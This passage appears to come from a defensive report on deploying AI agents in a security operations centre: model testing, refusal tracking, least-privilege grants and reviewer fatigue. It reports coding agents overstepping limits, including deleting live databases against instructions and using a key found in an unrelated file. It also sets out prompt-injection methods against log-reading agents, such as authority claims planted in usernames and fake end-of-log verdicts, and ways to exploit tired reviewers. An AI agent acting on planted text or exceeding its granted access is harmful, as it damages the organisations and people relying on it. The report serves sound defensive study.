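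The weakest evidence comes from *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, January 2026), which tested a prototype triage agent on six synthetic alerts. The agent sorted all six correctly, while a set of fixed rules caught 75% of the attacks, which implies that the rules missed one attack out of four. The paper's conclusion that language models can reduce missed detections is based on that one alert.

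### How many attacks a test needs

The prototype caught all four attacks, but an assistant that detects only 47% of attacks would do the same about 5% of the time (0.47⁴). By the usual 95% standard, the result only rules out detection rates below 47%.

The same reasoning works for any test without a miss. If the miss rate is m, an assistant catches all of n attacks with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for m gives the highest miss rate still compatible with the result. When n is large, this is approximately:

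**highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ n**

The 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20. Thirty attacks without a miss support a claim that the miss rate is below about 10%, and 300 without a miss support a claim that it is below about 1%. The shortcut is inaccurate for very small tests. With four attacks it gives 75%, while the exact figure is 53%. After a single miss, the 3 becomes about 4.7, so one miss in 300 attacks supports only the weaker claim that the miss rate is below about 1.6%.

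The rule assumes that the attacks are independent and resemble future ones. Three hundred alerts from one scanning campaign are closer to one attack than to 300. The invented organisation sees 10 attack alerts a day, so it could collect 300 in a month, but most might be routine password guessing. If it has records of only 30 stolen accounts, a model that catches all 30 could still miss 10% of account thefts.

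### Building the organisation's own test

Before testing, the SOC should settle on everything it intends to use, including the model version, the reasoning effort, the instructions and the search tools. If engineers adjust the instructions after seeing the results, they need new cases for the final score, because they may have tuned the assistant to the old ones. Tsegai and colleagues set aside 170 alerts for such adjustments and scored AIDA on different ones.

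The first set of test cases is past attacks whose outcome the SOC already knows. An engineer copies the logs from around each attack into a separate SIEM and removes the tickets, closing notes and later alerts that would reveal the answer. The assistant then starts from the original alert. The SOC only has records of attacks it noticed, which are probably the easier ones, so it can add attacks staged by a penetration tester, including quiet ones that the existing tools missed.

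Some test cases should contain several weak alerts instead of one clear one. Lee, writing for SANS, reports that the early probes at Hugging Face each looked too minor to escalate. He also describes logs full of the attacking agents' monologues. An assistant tested only on tidy evidence may handle such logs badly.

**Harmless look-alikes.** The second set contains harmless events that resemble attacks, such as nightly backups, an employee logging in from abroad, or an administrator's script that accesses every machine. In one ALERT-BENCH case, an agent mistook seven logins within three minutes for an attack, though the pattern was consistent with a mail program reconnecting.

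Look-alikes are useful for finding faults, but they exaggerate the false-alarm rate because they are unusually difficult. To estimate that rate, the SOC should run the assistant on about 3,000 ordinary alerts, a day and a half's supply. Analysts only need to check the 70 or so that the assistant passes on. Because only about 15 of the 3,000 will be real attacks, they can count the rest as harmless when calculating the rate.

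**Planted instructions.** Next, the engineer takes attack alerts that the assistant handled correctly and plants an instruction in the logs, such as a claim in the browser name that the activity is an authorised test. The engineer runs each alert with and without the instruction to see whether it changes the verdict. The engineer should vary the wording and position of the instructions, and include some that call for a forbidden search instead of closing the alert.

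**Attack material.** The last set is mainly for counting refusals. It contains scrambled scripts, exploit code and malware from past incidents for the assistant to explain or decode. Replacing this material with polite descriptions would defeat the purpose, because Campbell and colleagues found that models refused requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. Each request is also worth trying with and without a statement of authorisation, because Scale Labs reports the highest refusal rates for requests that combined such a statement with attack vocabulary.

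A vague answer, a blocked request and an answer in the wrong format all leave the analyst without a result, so the SOC should count them together as unusable and record the reason for each. It should also record which model answered, because otherwise it might credit one model with another's work. Kilo's *Fable before and after* reports that in a run of 5,408 steps addressed to Fable, Opus handled 861, and in 53 sessions Fable handled none. Kilo sells software for coding agents, and its tasks resembled the kind that trigger a switch from Fable to Opus, so the share of steps Opus handles could be very different in a SOC.

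Each case should run at least three times. A model that catches a stolen account twice and misses it once has a problem that a single run would probably hide. The repeats measure consistency and don't count as extra attacks in the 3/n rule.

If the assistant will write reports, experienced analysts should score the reports separately, without knowing which model wrote them. For *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) interviewed 15 practitioners about what makes a good report. The practitioners' criteria include a clear conclusion, concrete next steps in order of priority, and facts stated with their assumptions. Spelling mattered much less to them than content. A report that says "suspicious login, monitor the situation" would fail the first two criteria, even if it were well written.

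Even a thorough test can't rule out a hidden trigger in a model's weights.

### What the error rates mean each day

Suppose one candidate catches 95% of attacks and wrongly passes on 2% of harmless alerts. In the invented organisation's daily queue of 10 attack alerts and 1,990 harmless ones, the results are:

- attacks passed on: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- harmless alerts passed on: 1,990 × 0.02 ≈ 40
- attacks closed: 10 × 0.05 = 0.5

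Analysts therefore receive about 49 escalations a day, of which 19% are real, and the assistant misses one attack every two days. If the analysts did nothing else with their 57 hours, they could spend more than an hour on each escalation.

The candidate closes about 1,951 alerts a day, and one in 3,900 of these is an attack. On the earlier figures, letting an assistant close alerts alone saves money only if that share is below one in 4,000. The missed attacks cost about $10,000 a day, slightly more than the $9,750 or so it would cost to have people read all the closed alerts. Despite its 95% detection rate, this candidate is therefore slightly too weak to close every kind of alert unchecked.

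At the same false-alarm rate, the miss rate would have to be below about 4.9%. If a candidate missed none of 60 attacks, the result would support the SOC's claim that its miss rate is low enough, but a model with a true miss rate of 2% would miss at least one attack 70% of the time. With 300 attacks, a candidate can miss up to eight and the result still supports the claim, so a larger test is less likely to reject a good model.

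In ALERT-BENCH, where 18% of all alerts were attacks, 95% of the alerts that AIDA passed on were real. Attacks make up a smaller share of alerts in the invented organisation, so with the same error rates AIDA would pass on about 33 alerts a day, of which only 29% would be real. A buyer therefore can't judge what a vendor's 95% figure means for their own organisation without knowing the share of attacks in the vendor's test.

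### Whether to trust the assistant's confidence

The rule for acting without waiting depends on a probability, and an assistant can produce one just by writing "95% confident". In the mail-login case, the agent that was wrong reported 0.95 confidence, and the agent that corrected it reported 0.90.

To check such figures, the SOC groups its test alerts by stated confidence and counts the real attacks in each group. If only 60% of the alerts marked "90% likely to be an attack" were attacks, it should treat a stated 90% as 60%. Chowdhury and Tanvir applied standard statistical versions of this correction to their two classifiers. They also simulated analysts who saw the raw scores and waited for 70% confidence before escalating. With one classifier, these analysts missed 32,490 attacks, compared with 23,693 at a 50% cut-off. Showing people uncorrected scores can therefore make decisions worse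 if it leads them to demand more certainty.

Even a correct figure from the test needs adjusting for the live queue, because the test contains a much larger share of attacks. The odds (the probability of an attack divided by the probability of a harmless event) change as follows:

**live odds = test odds × (odds of an attack in the live queue ÷ odds of an attack in the test)**

Suppose a test contains equal numbers of attacks and harmless alerts, and 90% of the alerts marked "90%" are attacks. The odds that an alert with that mark is an attack are 9 to 1 in the test. The live queue has one attack for every 199 harmless alerts, so the odds for the same mark fall to 9 to 199, a probability of 4.3%. That is above the 1% threshold for isolating a laptop but far below the 62.5% threshold for isolating the login server.

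To justify isolating the server, the assistant would need a confidence level at which 99.7% of the test alerts were attacks. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about 1,000 alerts at that level, all of them attacks. The organisation will never have that many relevant cases, which is another reason to keep a person in charge of the server. These figures assume that the harmless alerts in the test resemble those in the queue. If the harmless test alerts are mostly difficult look-alikes, the probability that a live alert is an attack will be higher than the formula suggests.

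### Choosing by task

The table gives invented results for three candidates. Candidate B is the one with 95% detection.

| Result | A: large hosted | B: small hosted | C: large self-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed, of 300 | 6 | 15 | 8 |
| Harmless alerts passed on, of 3,000 | 90 | 60 | 90 |
| Verdicts changed by planted text, of 200 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Attack-material requests unusable, of 100 | 30 | 22 | 1 |
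| Cost | $0.11 per alert | $0.02 per alert | $24 per hour |

The SOC should set some conditions that a candidate must meet whatever its other scores, because a low price doesn't make up for missed attacks or verdicts changed by planted text. Without such conditions, a weighted average of these results could easily put B first, since it is cheap and raises the fewest false alarms. For triage, the invented organisation allows at most eight missed attacks and two changed verdicts. For malware and exploit analysis, it allows at most five unusable answers. The provider's data terms must also permit the task. The SOC should write these limits down before the test, or it may be tempted to relax them for a favourite.

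B fails both conditions for triage, while A passes them but fails the one for attack material. C passes all three.

Cisco Talos recommends a slightly different order. It first drops any model that another model equals or beats on score, cost, time and consistency, and clearly beats on at least one of them. It then applies minimum requirements to the rest. This works if the four measures cover everything that matters, but they leave out the refusal rate. A model that rarely refuses could therefore be dropped in favor of one that does better on all four measures but refuses half the work. Applying the requirements first avoids this problem.

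C could do all the work. It missed eight attacks and A missed six, but that difference is weak evidence that A is better. If both missed the same three attacks, A alone missed three others and C alone missed five. Two equally good models would split at least that unevenly 73% of the time by chance. The invented organisation therefore decides on cost. Running C all year costs about $210,000 and running A costs about $80,000, while renting C for 100 hours of incidents costs $2,400. The organisation chooses A for triage and sends attack material to C, which is also the fallback.

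Running both models on every alert and passing on whatever either one flags would catch more attacks. In ALERT-BENCH, passing on whatever any of the five designs flagged would have caught 88% of the attacks, compared with 60% for the best design alone. But it would also have passed on 14% of the harmless alerts, which would mean about 280 false alarms a day in the invented organisation. This arrangement makes sense for a few important systems, where a missed attack would do serious damage.

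Reasoning effort can vary by task as well. One reviewer in the Talos test cost about $14 at Sol's highest setting and $1.36 at its lowest. At those rates, 49 escalations a day would cost almost $250,000 a year at the highest setting and $24,000 at the lowest. An escalation usually involves fewer logs than the Talos task, so the actual costs should be lower, but the tenfold difference still favors saving the highest setting for difficult cases.

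### Tracking refusals after the choice

Bianco argues that a SOC should keep measuring refusals once the model is in use. He calls the time lost to them a "safety penalty", which attackers avoid by picking another model. He thinks the penalty was worth accepting when hosted models reasoned much better than open-weight ones, but that most of this advantage has now gone. He wants organisations to have "operational sovereignty", meaning the final say over what their AI may do. An organisation can keep a fallback for refused work or use a model that won't refuse it.

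Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* adds that a SOC should set its own restrictions in the software that runs its agents. It could then lift a restriction for an authorised investigation, which it can't do with a provider's safeguards.

Cisco sells security products, so it benefits if customers control AI through their own security software instead of relying on the model's provider. Bianco's claim about the shrinking advantage is also stronger for triage, where a small open-weight model matched GPT-4.1, than for difficult forensic work. But tracking refusals requires no Cisco product and costs very little. For most organisations, the fallback seems the better of his two options. A main model that never refuses gives no protection against planted instructions or a dishonest employee, and a small SOC may never build its own restrictions.

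A count of refusals is most useful if it covers each task separately, because an overall rate could hide a change in one task among thousands of routine triage requests. If the model normally refuses two in 100 malware requests, six or more refusals in the next 100 would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. If the SOC sees that many, it should rerun its test on attack material, since the provider has probably changed something.

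### Practising the switch

In his SANS article, Lee wants security leaders to set a date for testing an open-weight fallback before an incident. But a model that did well in a test can still fail when someone has to start it in a hurry, so the SOC should also practise starting it quickly.

In the drill, an engineer replays a past incident and disables the main model's API key without telling the analysts when. The drill measures the time from the first failed request to the first usable answer from the fallback. Suppose that in the invented organisation's first drill, four minutes pass before anyone notices, the rented machine takes 12 minutes to start, and the analysts need another 25 to find out that the fallback writes its search requests in a different format. The switch has taken 41 minutes, and 57 alerts are waiting. The average intruder would have reached other machines after 29 minutes.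 An automatic warning and a corrected format might cut the switch to about 15 minutes, but the organisation would need a second drill to confirm this.

The SOC should also rehearse a case where the main model is working but refuses a request partway through an investigation. The software then has to send the fallback the refused request and the evidence gathered so far, and return the result to the same investigation. If it sends only the request, the fallback will have to repeat the earlier searches.

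The SOC should repeat both drills whenever it changes either model or that model's instructions or tools. The drills should use the accounts and permissions that the fallback would have in a real emergency. Otherwise, an engineer may discover during an emergency that the fallback can't read the logs, and be tempted to give it an administrator's password.

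## Granting administrative privileges

An agent that has an administrator's password can do everything the administrator can. But an agent that isolates laptops overnight needs permission to do so, so the SOC can't withhold all access. The SOC should follow the principle of least privilege, which means granting only the access that a task needs, for only as long as the task needs it.

### Three ways a privileged agent does harm

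The first is plain error. If the network has reassigned the accounts laptop's old address to the finance director's computer, an agent trying to isolate the laptop might isolate the director's computer instead. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) gave eight models cloud logs to investigate and tools for running commands. On the ten logs that contained ordinary faults and no planted text, Meta's Llama 3.3 tried to run a dangerous command 44% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 18% of the time.

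The second is prompt injection, where somebody steers the agent with planted text.

In the third, the agent exceeds its task to reach its goal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) comments on a press report about an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The six agencies' May guidance gives an example closer to a SOC's work, in which an agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates because they require restarts. An agent told to reduce the number of open alerts could likewise switch off the rules that raise them.

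Better testing reduces errors, and filters catch some planted text, but neither does much to stop an agent from exceeding its task. Limiting the agent's access reduces the damage in all three cases, because the limits apply regardless of why the agent attempts an action.

### From a log entry to a change

Suppose the invented organisation lets its agent repair faults on servers as well as investigate alerts. An outsider opens the organisation's public login page and, posing as maintenance staff, types into the username field that the server's security software is causing the login failures and that the documented fix is to switch it off. The server logs the attempted username from every failed login, so it records the message. The outsider repeats this until a detection rule fires.

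The agent picks up the alert and searches the logs. Its model receives the operator's instructions, the alert and the search results as one text, in which nothing reliably separates the operator's sentences from an outsider's. The planted sentence looks like the explanation the agent was searching for, so the agent calls the tool that switches off the security software. The server checks the agent's credentials, which are valid, and makes the change.

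The outsider never had a password, and the change appears in the records as a routine one made by a trusted account, which may delay discovery. Security engineers call a program that misuses its authority for someone else in this way a "confused deputy".

Shah tested each of 32 planted texts five times on every model. A model's first dangerous command was exactly the planted one in anywhere from 0% of trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3), with OpenAI's GPT-4o at 52.5%. Texts that resembled real maintenance notes worked better than crude ones. In five trials of each text, GPT-4o never followed one marked "SYSTEM OVERRIDE" but always followed one that cited an invented procedure number.

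Microsoft's filter detected only one of the 32 texts and Google's detected none, although both recognised the same texts when they were not in a log. The test harness intercepted the agents' commands, so they did no damage. The agents could attempt any command, and a more restricted agent would do less harm.

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, found that outsiders with no access could steer agents that maintain IT systems in 90% of 180 trials. The trials used OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025.

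### Why security agents are especially exposed

A SOC's agent reads hostile text all day, while most agents encounter it only occasionally, in an email or on a web page. Attackers choose the web addresses they request, the browser names they send and the usernames they try, and the SOC stores all of these as evidence. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that a single request can carry both the attack and an instruction for the agent to overlook it. Triage increases the exposure because the detection rules select the log entries that attackers are most likely to have written.

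Pandey and Bhujang planted four kinds of text in synthetic logs and gave the logs to GPT-4o mini, a small, older model with no tools. The model never labelled an attack harmless when the text told it to ignore its instructions, but it did so for 68% of attacks when the text falsely claimed authority, such as a note from a "SOC admin".

Summaries were even more vulnerable, with 96% corrupted by a fake end-of-log marker followed by a verdict of harmless. Hardly any of these summaries described the attack as harmless outright. Most omitted it, played it down or included a conclusion that nobody needed to act, so searching for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them.

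The strongest defence reduced the attacks' average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. Both averages include two kinds of text that almost always failed. An attacker who used only the other two would have succeeded about half the time against the undefended model and about a quarter of the time against the strongest defence. Current models may resist better, as Sonnet 4.6 did in Shah's test, but the SOC can't assume that every attack will fail.

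Pasquini and colleagues propose removing text written by outsiders from the logs before an agent reads them. This suits an agent that repairs web servers, since the username someone entered in a login attempt rarely explains an outage. In a security operations center, however, that text is often the evidence. An agent can't investigate an attack that consists of a strange web address if the address has been removed from the logs.

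According to slides from the 2026 Black Hat Asia security conference, people have already observed injection attacks aimed at AI-based security analysis, and forensic tools often run with elevated privileges.

### Three companies that gave agents too much access

The best-documented cases of damage involve coding agents and no attacker. The damage was possible because the agents had the kind of access a SOC might grant.

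In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze on changes. The freeze was apparently an instruction and not a permission setting, since the agent could still write to the database. Removing the agent's write access during the freeze would have prevented the deletion.

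A similar accident happened on 24 April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings for car-rental businesses. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using a key it had searched for and found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, rental businesses had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

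The agent's instructions told it not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* quotes Crane as writing that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." When he asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken. A model's explanation after the event isn't reliable evidence of why it acted, though the press gave this "confession" a lot of attention.

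Crane had created the key to manage web domains, but it covered everything in the account. He complains that Railway offered no way to limit keys. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that customers could limit a key to one project, but concedes that the setup process didn't make this option obvious. A project key might not have helped, because a key that can change the live project's domains may also be able to delete its data unless the provider also limits keys by type of action.

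Two other limits would have helped. If the agent had run under an account that could open only the files for its task, it wouldn't have found the key. A delay before deletion would have made the mistake easy to undo. Railway already held deletions for 48 hours when a customer made them on its website, but carried them out immediately when a program sent the command. Tom's Hardware also reports that Railway later recovered the data. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announces that the 48-hour delay now covers commands from programs too.

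The third case happened at Amazon in December 2025, when an engineer was using Kiro, the company's AI coding tool. The incident interrupted a service for 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon calls it an extremely limited event that affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers, with the same permissions, and that the engineers involved did not need a second person's approval.

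Amazon blames user error. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had "a role with broader permissions than expected". Amazon is right that a person with that role could have caused the same outage, but this is a good reason to give the agent a narrower role than the engineer's. Amazon now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data-security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. The count can't show how common such damage is without a figure for the agents that ran safely.

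Better models don't remove the need for limits. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to stay inside a test environment. Instructions have some effect. When Shah told models to report their findings and not execute any fixes, most stopped running planted commands almost entirely, but Llama 3.3 still ran them in 30% of trials. The SOC should give such instructions and also set limits that hold when the model doesn't follow them.

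### Identity, reading and credentials

The agent needs its own account. If it uses an analyst's, it gets all her permissions, the records don't show which of them made a change, and nobody can lock the agent out without locking her out too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a register, and want unlisted agents denied access. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, the security chief of a company that sells data-access software, argues that agents should be trusted less than the people they work for. If an agent passes part of a task to a second agent, he would give the second one only the access that part requires.

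Next, the SOC should separate reading from making changes. The agencies suggest distinct "Reader" and "Actuator" roles. In the invented organisation, the reader is the agent that searches the logs. If it wants a laptop isolated, it fills in a short form with the alert number, the laptop's number in the device register and an action from a menu. The actuator is an ordinary program with no language model. It reads the form but never the logs, so a sentence planted in a log can't reach it.

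An attacker may still trick the reader into naming the wrong laptop, so the actuator can check that the alert came from the laptop it named, using the number recorded by the security software. Nguyen tested a similar defence on a working system in which a model reads logs and changes the firewall. The defence required every detail of a privileged action to come from a trusted field rather than free text. Three of eight staged attacks caused a harmful action without the defence, and none did with it. By the method used earlier for miss rates, eight trials without a failure only rule out a failure rate above about 31%, and the test covered one model on one system. The principle still seems sound because it doesn't rely on the model recognising an attack.

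Read access needs limits too. The PocketOS agent gained the ability to delete by reading a file, so a SOC's read-only agent should have no access to stored passwords or keys.

The actuator should also use short-lived credentials. When the actuator receives a valid form, a separate program issues a credential that can isolate one named laptop and expires after five minutes, so anyone who finds it in a file the next day can't use it. Short lifetimes don't protect against a misled agent, which can ask for a new credential, so the program that issues credentials must check every request against the other limits. The agencies warn that an agent whose permissions are checked only at start-up may keep using an approval that no longer applies.

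### Limits enforced outside the model

The menu on the form should be a fixed list of permitted actions, enforced by software between the agent and the organisation's systems. A list of forbidden actions is weaker, because somebody has to think of every harmful command in advance. Shah recommends approving reads automatically, sending changes to a person, and blocking changes to permissions and open-ended commands. The invented organisation would also approve isolating a laptop automatically, because the cost rule favours acting at once.

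The list only works if the agent can't bypass it. Railway had built safeguards into its website, but the PocketOS agent sent its command straight to an older interface that lacked them. An engineer should therefore use the agent's credentials to try a forbidden action directly on the system, without going through the software that enforces the list. For a purchased product, Scott would ask the vendor to show what happens when an authorised agent requests data it doesn't need. Some products block the request, and others only report it afterwards.

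Some systems need protection from every automatic action. In one of Nguyen's attacks, the undefended agent blocked the network gateway, which could cut off the whole site. It is safer for the SOC to name the group of machines the agent may act on, and protect everything else by default, than to list protected systems such as the gateway, login server, backups and SIEM. A server installed next month would be missing from such a list until someone added it. The permitted group should leave out the laptops of the SOC and IT staff, who would have to undo the agent's mistakes.

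A cap on actions per hour limits the damage when the agent makes the same mistake repeatedly. The software that enforces the cap should count actions across all copies of the agent, since ten copies with a cap of five each could isolate 50 laptops an hour.

The SOC also has to test that it can reverse each action. PocketOS had backups, but Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so they seemed to be lost with it, and Crane first had to restore a three-month-old copy. A technician should isolate a laptop and release it again with the agent switched off, because people will probably need to release laptops when the agent has failed.

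Finally, the agent must not be able to change its own permissions or logs. The agencies want agents kept in areas where they can't write to logs. They describe an agent that installs updates and has broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, which destroys the evidence in the logs.

Such power can also be indirect. An agent that can disable any account could disable the account of the engineer about to revoke its access, and one that can reset passwords could take over an administrator's account. An agent could also loosen its own limits by changing the settings of the software that enforces them, so those settings should sit on a machine the agent can't reach.

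### One grant in full

The table sets out the invented organisation's permission for its agent to isolate laptops.

| Limit | Setting |
|---|---|
| Account | Used by this agent only |
| May read | Alerts, logs and the device register, but no passwords or keys |
| May change | Isolates a laptop, and can't release one |
| Machines | Employee laptops in the register, except those of SOC and IT staff; never servers |
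| Credential | Valid for one laptop, for five minutes |
| Cap | Five isolations in any 60 minutes |
| Reversal | Automatic release after four hours, unless an analyst confirms the isolation |
| Notice | Pages the on-call analyst at each isolation, again after three hours without an answer, and at any sixth request |
| Own permissions and logs | No access |

The agent can't release laptops because an intruder would want an infected one reconnected. The enforcing software runs the four-hour timer, so the release still happens if the agent crashes.

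Suppose the agent may isolate 3,000 laptops and goes wrong in the worst possible way, isolating innocent employees' machines as fast as it can. At one a second and with no cap, it finishes in 50 minutes. At $200 each, the damage is

**3,000 × $200 = $600,000**

and probably more, since the help desk can't visit 3,000 people in a morning. If the agent could also isolate the login server, that would add another $500,000.

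With the cap, the agent isolates five laptops in the first hour, which costs $1,000. If nobody stops it, it isolates 120 in a day. The automatic release also limits how many are offline at the same time:

**5 per hour × 4 hours = 20 laptops**

| | Cost in the first hour | Cost in 24 hours | Laptops offline after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $600,000 | $600,000 or more | 3,000 |
| Cap only | $1,000 | $24,000 | 120 |
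| Cap and automatic release | $1,000 | At most $24,000 | 20 |

The limit applies "in any 60 minutes" because a count that restarted on the hour would let the agent isolate five laptops at 9:59 and five more at 10:01. With hourly restarts, as many as 25 laptops could be offline at once.

The automatic release is harder to justify than the cap. About one in seven of the alerts that the organisation's chosen triage model passes on is a real attack. If every isolated laptop has that probability, releasing one that nobody has examined risks an average loss of $20,000 ÷ 7, or about $2,900. Leaving it isolated risks $200, so release is the wrong default in a single case.

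Releasing isolated laptops after four hours without an analyst's answer pays off when the agent malfunctions and the pages don't get through. The agent could isolate 310 laptops between 6 p.m. on Friday and 8 a.m. on Monday. Without the release, all of them would be offline when people arrived for work, at a cost of $62,000. The release would reduce that to 20 laptops and $4,000, and the $58,000 saved would cover the cost of about 20 releases of unexamined laptops. The organisation should therefore keep the release only if its analysts almost always answer within four hours. If they often don't, it should leave the laptops isolated and work on making the pages more reliable.

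An attacker can also exploit the cap by triggering five false isolations and then using a sixth laptop for the real attack. The sixth request pages the analyst, so the attacker gains only the time she takes to respond. The grant's limits reduce only the damage from wrong isolations. They don't help if planted text persuades the agent that a real attack is harmless, because the agent will then isolate nothing.

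### Whether tight limits cost too much speed

One objection to limiting an agent is that this slows it down, and an agent is useful in containment because it is fast. An agent that has to wait for permission may act too late against the fastest attacks.

Most of the limits cause hardly any delay. Checking a form against a list and issuing a credential should take well under a second, while the agent's investigation may take minutes. Only the cap makes the agent wait for a person before isolating a laptop, and it rarely applies. The chosen model passes on about 70 alerts a day. If a third concern laptops and all of those arrive during ten working hours, the agent makes about 2.3 requests an hour. If the requests are independent, more than five arrive in about 3% of hours, or roughly once every three working days.

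A fast-spreading attack is the difficult case because the requests are not independent. If malware reaches 40 laptops in a few minutes, the agent isolates five and the other 35 wait for approval. The analyst shouldn't have to approve them one at a time. The grant could let her raise the cap to 50 for one hour with a single decision, which increases the worst case for that hour to $10,000 while somebody is watching. If she takes ten minutes to answer, the cap leaves the malware on 35 laptops for ten more minutes.

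An organisation that fears such attacks could set the permanent cap at ten, which adds at most $1,000 to the worst hour. Five is a sensible cap for this organisation, which receives 2.3 requests an hour, but a larger organisation would need a higher cap.

The loss of speed is greater for servers, which the agent is never allowed to isolate on its own. The organisation can recover some of that speed by letting the agent block only the machine that is sending suspicious requests, the narrower action suggested earlier. That action needs its own cap and a tested way to undo it.

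Abdelwahab describes the pattern behind Railway's own safeguards as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". The same pattern suits a SOC, which can isolate a laptop immediately and wait until morning to wipe it.

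## How much a human reviewer can check

The invented organisation limits the agent's access but still leaves many decisions to people. Analysts investigate the alerts that the assistant passes on, confirm some of the closures it recommends, and approve requests to isolate the login server or wipe a computer. These checks protect the organisation only if the analysts have time for them and are still paying attention.

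### Hours of work

Suppose an analyst on an eight-hour shift spends six hours on alerts and the rest on meetings, handovers and breaks. The table shows how much work each kind of check creates.

| What people check | Number a day | Minutes each | Hours a day | Analysts on duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every alert, briefly | 2,000 | 2 | 67 | 11 |
| Every alert, thoroughly | 2,000 | 12 | 400 | 67 |
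| Escalations from the candidate with 95% detection | 49 | 12 | 10 | 1.6 |
| Escalations from the chosen model | 70 | 12 | 14 | 2.3 |
| Closures that the chosen model recommends | 480 | 2 | 16 | 2.7 |

The organisation would need to employ about 16 analysts to have 11 on duty every day of the week. It employs ten, who supply 43 hours a day at six hours a shift, so they can't read everything even briefly.

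If the assistant sorts the alerts first, the analysts have 12 minutes for each one it passes on. But an analyst who reads only these escalations can correct only false alarms, because she never sees the attacks that the assistant closes. With the chosen model, the assistant closes an attack about once every five days.

Analysts check the recommended closures to catch those attacks. The chosen model would close about 1,930 alerts a day. An analyst would have to confirm about a quarter of these closures, the share assumed in the table to lack the long harmless record that the assistant needs to close an alert alone. Together with the 70 escalations, this takes 30 of the team's 43 hours. The work fits into an average day, but a fast-spreading attack could produce 40 escalations, or eight hours of work, in ten minutes.

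### A model of a tiring reviewer

Even a reviewer with enough time may check less carefully as approval requests pile up, a decline called approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models its effect on a system that sends risky actions to a person for approval, and finds that sending more of them can make the outcome less safe.

The model uses 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. Turan labelled 42 of them as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A language model gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score at or above a threshold go to the reviewer, and the rest run without review.

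The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until she reaches her capacity. After that, her chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with every review:

**reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity)**

In the model, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 reviews catches 60% of dangerous actions at her 45th review and 20%, the minimum, from the 65th onwards. The model includes no breaks, so she never recovers.

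| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the threshold is too high, dangerous actions run without review, but if it is too low, the reviewer uses up her attention on safe actions and then approves dangerous ones. Turan also calculated the best threshold for a reviewer who never tires, counting a forbidden action that runs as 50 times as bad as a needless request, and found that the system should send her almost every action.

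No people took part in this study, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. Two thirds of the actions were dangerous, unlike the alerts in any SOC, so 64% isn't a target for anyone. A reviewer with a capacity of 125 would do best by reviewing everything, so the load matters only relative to reviewers' capacity.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many attacks the invented organisation's analysts would catch. If 11 analysts shared all 2,000 alerts, each would read about 182. With a capacity of 25, they would recognise only 40% of the attacks on average, or four a day. If three analysts shared the chosen model's 70 escalations, each would read about 23, which is within their capacity, and they would catch all of the 9.8 attacks a day that the model passes on. The capacity of 25 is a guess, but the comparison doesn't depend much on it,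 because reading everything would catch more attacks only if the analysts stayed more than 98% reliable through all 182 alerts.

An attacker can exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. Turan simulated this with a reviewer capacity of 25. When the system sent 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, the malicious action got through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. When the system sent 26%, the attack always failed with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. With 250, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time under either setting. Anyone who can reach an organisation's login page can trigger alerts, so a SOC's analysts don't fully control their workload.

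### How users of coding agents handle requests

Real users seem to become less careful over time. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they read nothing when they had three hours left before a deadline. People tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the true figures may be worse.

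Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure from Anthropic, whose users approve 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent. This rate is weak evidence of careless review, because a careful reviewer would also approve 93% of requests if that many were sensible. A perfect reviewer would confirm more than 99.9% of the closures the invented assistant recommended. A long run of approvals is therefore also poor evidence that the reviewer read what they approved.

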